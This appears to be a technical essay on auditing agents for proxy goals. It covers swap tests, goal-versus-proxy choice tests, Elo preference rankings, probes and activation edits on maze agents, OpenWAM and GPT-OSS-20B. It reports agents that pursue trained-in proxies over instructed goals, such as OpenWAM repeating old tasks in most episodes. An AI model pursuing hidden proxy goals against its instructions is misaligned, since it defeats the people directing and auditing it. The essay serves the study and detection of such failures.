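In a swap test, the same agent starts from the same place in the same scene with different goals, and the auditor records where it ends up. For the comparison to be fair, the agent must be able to reach both goals, and each description must fit only one thing. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, built pairs of tasks like this for a simulated two-armed robot. The two instructions in a pair differ in only one respect, such as an object's colour or destination. They warn that swapping a red mug for another red object can make the instruction ambiguous, make the object harder to grasp, or make the program that judges success unreliable. They therefore checked in simulation that the robot could carry out the tasks.

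The following example uses invented numbers. A robot works in houses with two possible destinations, A and B. Told to go to A, it reaches A in 90% of runs. Told to go to B, it reaches A in 80% of runs and B in 15%. If *q* is the share of a benchmark's episodes that have A as the goal, the robot's success rate is

$$0.90\,q + 0.15\,(1-q).$$

The robot would have a success rate of 82.5% on a benchmark with 90% A-episodes and 52.5% on a balanced one. The higher rate suggests that it follows instructions well and the lower one that it often gets lost, but neither shows that it usually goes to A whatever the instruction.

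The swap test shows this by comparing how often the agent reaches A under the two goals. Changing the goal lowers that rate by only 10 percentage points, from 90% to 80%. For a perfect agent, it would fall by 100 points.

A difference of 10 points could also be partly luck. With 100 independent runs per goal, its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.05,$$

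or 5 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0 to 20 points, and the auditor can barely rule out that the goal has no effect on arrivals at A. Using 400 runs per goal would halve the standard error. Matching the runs in pairs can also help. If the robot's destination changes in only 10 of 100 matched pairs, each time from A to somewhere else, the standard error is 3 points. The pairs should come from different scenes or starting points, because an agent without any randomness would just repeat the same path.

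The robot reaches B in 15% of runs when told to go there. When told to go to A, it ends 90% of runs at A, so it reaches B in at most 10%. If it actually reaches B in close to 0% of those runs, the goal has some effect on where it goes. Success rates alone don't show this, so an auditor should record every destination under every goal.

It's also possible that the robot can't get to B. The auditor can test this by removing A and asking for B again, much as Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from their robot arm's table. If the robot now reaches B in most runs, it was probably able to do so all along.

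Real models can have equally lopsided results. Ji and colleagues tested OpenWAM, a robot-arm model that predicts future video as well as actions. It succeeded in 94.0% of episodes on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. When the researchers requested different but feasible tasks in LIBERO scenes, it completed the requested task in 5.1% of episodes and the original training task in 80.9%. These rates cover 50 tasks with 50 starting states each, so chance variation can't explain the gap.

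An agent with a proxy goal, such as the wall-colour agent, can pass a swap test, so an auditor also has to find out what the agent is looking for.

### Asking for something that isn't there

Zhao and colleagues also asked π0.5 for objects that were not in the scene. The arm reached for some other object in 99% of scenes and lifted one in 66%. The results were almost the same when the instruction just used the word "object". The researchers concluded that language can redirect the arm to a different target but doesn't fully control whether it grasps anything.

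The arm's training demonstrations all showed a robot picking something up, so it had little chance to learn that doing nothing can be correct. Its behavior therefore doesn't show that it has a hidden goal of getting a particular object. The result is still a practical concern, because a robot that can't find the requested medicine shouldn't bring a different one.

Where an agent stops may be more informative than the fact that it acts. An auditor could ask a household robot to find a refrigerator in a home without one. A frontier explorer with a good detector would search until it ran out of time, while a robot that had learned to treat the kitchen as the goal would stop there and report success. If a robot stopped in the same place whatever missing object it was asked for, the auditor could investigate that place as a default destination.

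### Choosing between two objects

An auditor can test whether an agent pursues the specified goal or a suspected proxy by putting the two in different places and seeing which one the agent chooses. The result is easy to misread, as in the earlier test where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a problem with that test. The agent received a shrunken image of the maze, and in a sample of mazes, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. If the two disappear independently, an agent with no preference would choose the gem about 65% of the time, because the gem would often be the only visible object.

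They built simpler mazes in which both objects were always visible and the agent could reach either one without crossing the other. They trained 100 agents with different random seeds and tested each in 1,000 new mazes. Most agents still strongly preferred the gem, so the original result held up.

An agent can also run into one object on its way to the other. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek paired a yellow line with an invisible object. The agent touched the invisible object first in about 20% of runs, although it can't have been looking for that object. They therefore treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

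The same reasoning gives a correction for weaker preferences. Suppose the agent heads for the gem in a share *s* of runs and for the line in the rest, and touches the wrong object first 20% of the time in either case. The observed share of runs that end at the gem is then

$$p = 0.8\,s + 0.2\,(1-s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{p-0.2}{0.6}.$$

If 65% of runs end at the gem, the agent was heading for it in about 75% of them. The 20% figure applies only to these mazes, so an auditor would have to measure it again in a building with different corridors.

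A choice rate also means little if the agent can no longer navigate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore reported how many steps each agent took to reach an object. A trained agent needed about 4, while random movement took about 96. Some agents became much slower when the test included a blue line, so their choices are poor evidence of what they prefer.

Sometimes the suspected proxy is an object that used to be useful or usually is useful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key first. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. In another grid, two equally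 short paths led to the goal, and a key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

If the model had no reason to prefer one path, the last figure should have been about 50%. Offering two equally good paths is a sensitive test because even a slight bias towards the key can decide the choice, but it doesn't show how far out of its way the model would go to reach the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association to follow the goal in its prompt.

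### Ranking everything an agent might pursue

Brown and Young used many pairwise choices to map the preferences of whole groups of agents. Twelve of their 108 main agents had trained on a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 had trained on one object and then on another. Each agent ran 100 episodes in each of 276 test environments, one for every pair from a set of 24 objects. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. Without the "neither" outcome, an indifferent agent would look as if it wanted one of the objects.

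They then checked whether each agent's choices fitted a single ranking. They gave each object a score *V*, using the Elo formula for rating chess players:

$$P(\text{A before B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A 400-point lead for A over B means that the agent should choose A ten times as often. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. This is an average over about 300 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It excludes pairs where the agent's preference was too close to a tie.

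The agents' preferences were mostly consistent, although the training reward never required them to rank unfamiliar objects. This finding also helps when an agent is competent but has no identifiable destination. If its choices among objects fit a stable ranking and it efficiently reaches the ones it prefers, there is good reason to think it is heading for something. However, the ranking doesn't explain what the agent responds to. An agent that heads for the strongest signal in the red part of its image could have a perfectly consistent ranking.

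The tests also uncovered the leftover preferences mentioned earlier. For example, one agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. The second round of training could not have revealed this, because its mazes contained no blue diamonds.

When the two goals shared a feature, agents sometimes learned little about the new goal. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross mainly developed a stronger preference for red, and its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. It could earn its reward in the second round by continuing to seek red objects. An auditor should therefore look for proxies in everything an agent trained on, including earlier rounds with different goals.

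Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from the sequence of training goals, which could help an auditor decide which proxies to test. They fitted it only to agents with one round of training and then applied it to agents with two. Its average error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.19, compared with 0.38 for a model that assigned every outcome the same probability. But they trained each agent with only one random seed. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change what an agent prefers, the patterns across many agents are more reliable than the ranking of any one agent.

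### One agent with two goals

An agent may pursue the goal in some situations and the proxy in others. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the cheese agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had appeared at random within the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. The researchers moved it elsewhere and kept only the 5,239 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner split at some point, which they called the decision square.

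The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of the mazes. To see whether its choice depended on the maze, Mini and colleagues tried to predict it from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps between those two squares. The decision square is where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was further away. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most, and leaving it out lowered the accuracy to 75.9%.

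Whether this agent seems to have the right goal therefore depends on the test mazes. If the cheese is always close to the corner, the agent will usually look well behaved, but it will look much worse if the cheese is at the other end of the maze. An auditor should vary the distances to the goal and the proxy and report the agent's choices separately for each combination of distances, since an overall average could hide the pattern.

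### Looking inside the maze agent

Mini and colleagues also searched the network for a representation of the cheese. About halfway through, the network has turned the image into 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 by 16. The researchers looked at these and found 11 whose values were high where the cheese was. They then tested whether the agent used this information.

They first replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from a different maze. If the channels only tell the rest of the network where the cheese is, the replacement should matter only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese's location differed and in 11% when it was the same. The channels affect the agent's choices mostly by carrying the cheese's location, but they must carry some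 other information too.

The effect looks much weaker when averaged over every square of the maze. In 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and 0.88% when it was the same. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by about 0.6% in either case. The averages are probably small partly because of the corridor problem described earlier, since at most squares the agent should do the same thing wherever the cheese is. The 0.88% is still higher than the figure for random channels, which is further evidence that the 11 channels do more than track cheese.

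In another experiment, Mini and colleagues changed one number out of 32,768. They set one square of one cheese channel to a high value, as if the cheese were there, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. This is like a swap test inside the network, and it needed no retraining. The agent sometimes ignored the imaginary cheese, just as it sometimes ignored the real cheese.

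To measure how well such edits worked, the researchers removed the cheese, picked a target square, and calculated the probability of each correct action on the way there. They combined these into a geometric mean, which gives the typical probability per step:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid o_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here *t* is the number of steps on the shortest path. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 2.6% of the time. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must track cheese in other ways that the researchers had not found.

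Even when an edit changes an agent's behaviour, it can be unclear why. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze and subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent then became much less likely to go for the cheese, often behaving as if the cheese were invisible. Adding the difference did not make it more likely to go for the cheese. The edit probably changed what the agent could see rather than how much it wanted cheese, but either change would produce the same behaviour at the decision square.

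### A readable goal may not be a used one

Auditors can also look for a goal with a probe, a small model trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. Finding the goal this way doesn't prove that the agent uses it. The goal is part of the network's input, so the early layers usually contain information about it. If the later layers cancel out that information, a probe on the early layers can still read the goal perfectly even though the agent ignores it.

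Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct how GPT-OSS-20B represented the grid. From the model's activity just before it began to reason, the probes identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. Their estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. The probes were much less accurate at identifying walls.

These maps could help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. A model that steps away from the goal because it has misread the goal's location may still be trying to reach it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been correct on the map the probes recovered. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

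The evidence is suggestive, but some of those matches must be coincidences. Often two of the four possible moves bring an agent closer to its goal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the recovered one, at about 87% against 82.5%. If the recovered maps accurately recorded what the model believed, its moves should have fitted them better than the real grid.

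Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the information they could read controlled the model's moves. They ran the model on a second grid, where the agent or the goal was in a different place and a different move was correct, and copied activity from that run into the original one. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even in layers where they could read the map with probes. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but that replaces everything the network has computed about the grid, which is almost the same as giving it a different grid. The result therefore doesn't show where the model represents the goal or how it uses that information.

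These experiments covered only three individual layers and the smallest grids. The information may exist in several layers at once, in which case the model could recover from a change to any one of them. A single failed edit therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. Probes have a similar limit, because they can detect information that the model doesn't use.

In OpenWAM, the robot-arm model that usually repeated its old tasks, Ji and colleagues found evidence of a goal signal that was present but too weak. They compared the network's activity at the locations of two objects, A and B, in the same scene. Let *D*ₐ be the activity at A minus the activity at B when the instruction asks for A, and let *D*ᵦ be the same difference when it asks for B. Then

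$$I = \frac{D_A - D_B}{2}, \qquad U = \frac{D_A + D_B}{2}.$$

*I* is the part that reverses when the instruction changes, and *U* is the part that stays the same. At one layer, the average *I* had a length of 3.4 and the average *U* a length of 26.1. These lengths don't directly compare the instruction with any habit of reaching for one of the objects, because *U* also includes harmless differences in how the objects look. But they are consistent with something else outweighing the instruction.

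A stronger test amplified *I* without retraining the model. On tasks where the arm had to pick up a different object from usual, adding 32 times *I* at the requested object raised the success rate from 3.8% to 53.0%. Shifting part of *U* towards the requested object worked about as well, at 50.8%. The model could therefore do many of the tasks it had been failing, and its network already contained a signal that could direct it to the right object. But such a large edit takes the network far outside its normal range, so the experiment doesn't show how much the signal normally contributes.

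Ji and colleagues also trained the model to make the requested object easier for a simple probe to read. This raised its success rate on the full set of changed requests from 5.1% to 65.1%, while completion of the old tasks fell from 80.9% to 11.4%. The length of *I* rose from 3.4 to 14.1, and its direction stayed about the same. In this model, making the goal more readable made the arm use it more. That may not happen in other networks, but an auditor can check by changing the signal and running another swap test.

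### Proxies that nobody has tested

An agent that passes all of these tests may still have a proxy goal. Suppose two robots go to the requested object in every test scene, including scenes with repainted walls and rearranged furniture, but one of them heads for the nearest window whenever a house has a skylight. If none of the test scenes has a skylight, both robots will produce the same results. This problem applies to any finite set of scenes, because a policy can always match the intended one in all of them and differ somewhere else.

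More runs don't solve this problem. If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen scenes, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such scenes. This is useful if the agent will work in similar buildings, but it guarantees nothing about scenes that the random selection would rarely or never include, which is where a proxy is most likely to have gone unnoticed in training.

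Arghal and colleagues cite a result by Amin and Singh (2016) that experiments can identify an agent's goal if the agent always maximises its reward, sees everything and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observer can design those environments freely. But an agent that has learned a shortcut is unlikely to generalise perfectly, and robots in buildings can't see through walls. Arghal and colleagues also cite Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), who proved limits on what an observer can infer from the behaviour of an agent whose internal picture of the world differs from the real one.

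Auditors can rule out the most likely proxies by starting with whatever usually accompanied the goal in training, such as a room, a position or a colour, but they can't expect to guess every proxy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained one group of agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line was visible in only one colour channel, so the researchers expected the agents to avoid the colour confusion they had seen before. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why. One agent also learned to go for a blue line over a green one, although it had trained only on red.

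The same audit may give a different result after retraining. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, an auditor who tests 100 agents has about an 82% chance of finding none like it. Developers would therefore need to repeat the tests whenever they retrain an agent with a new seed, even if they change nothing else.
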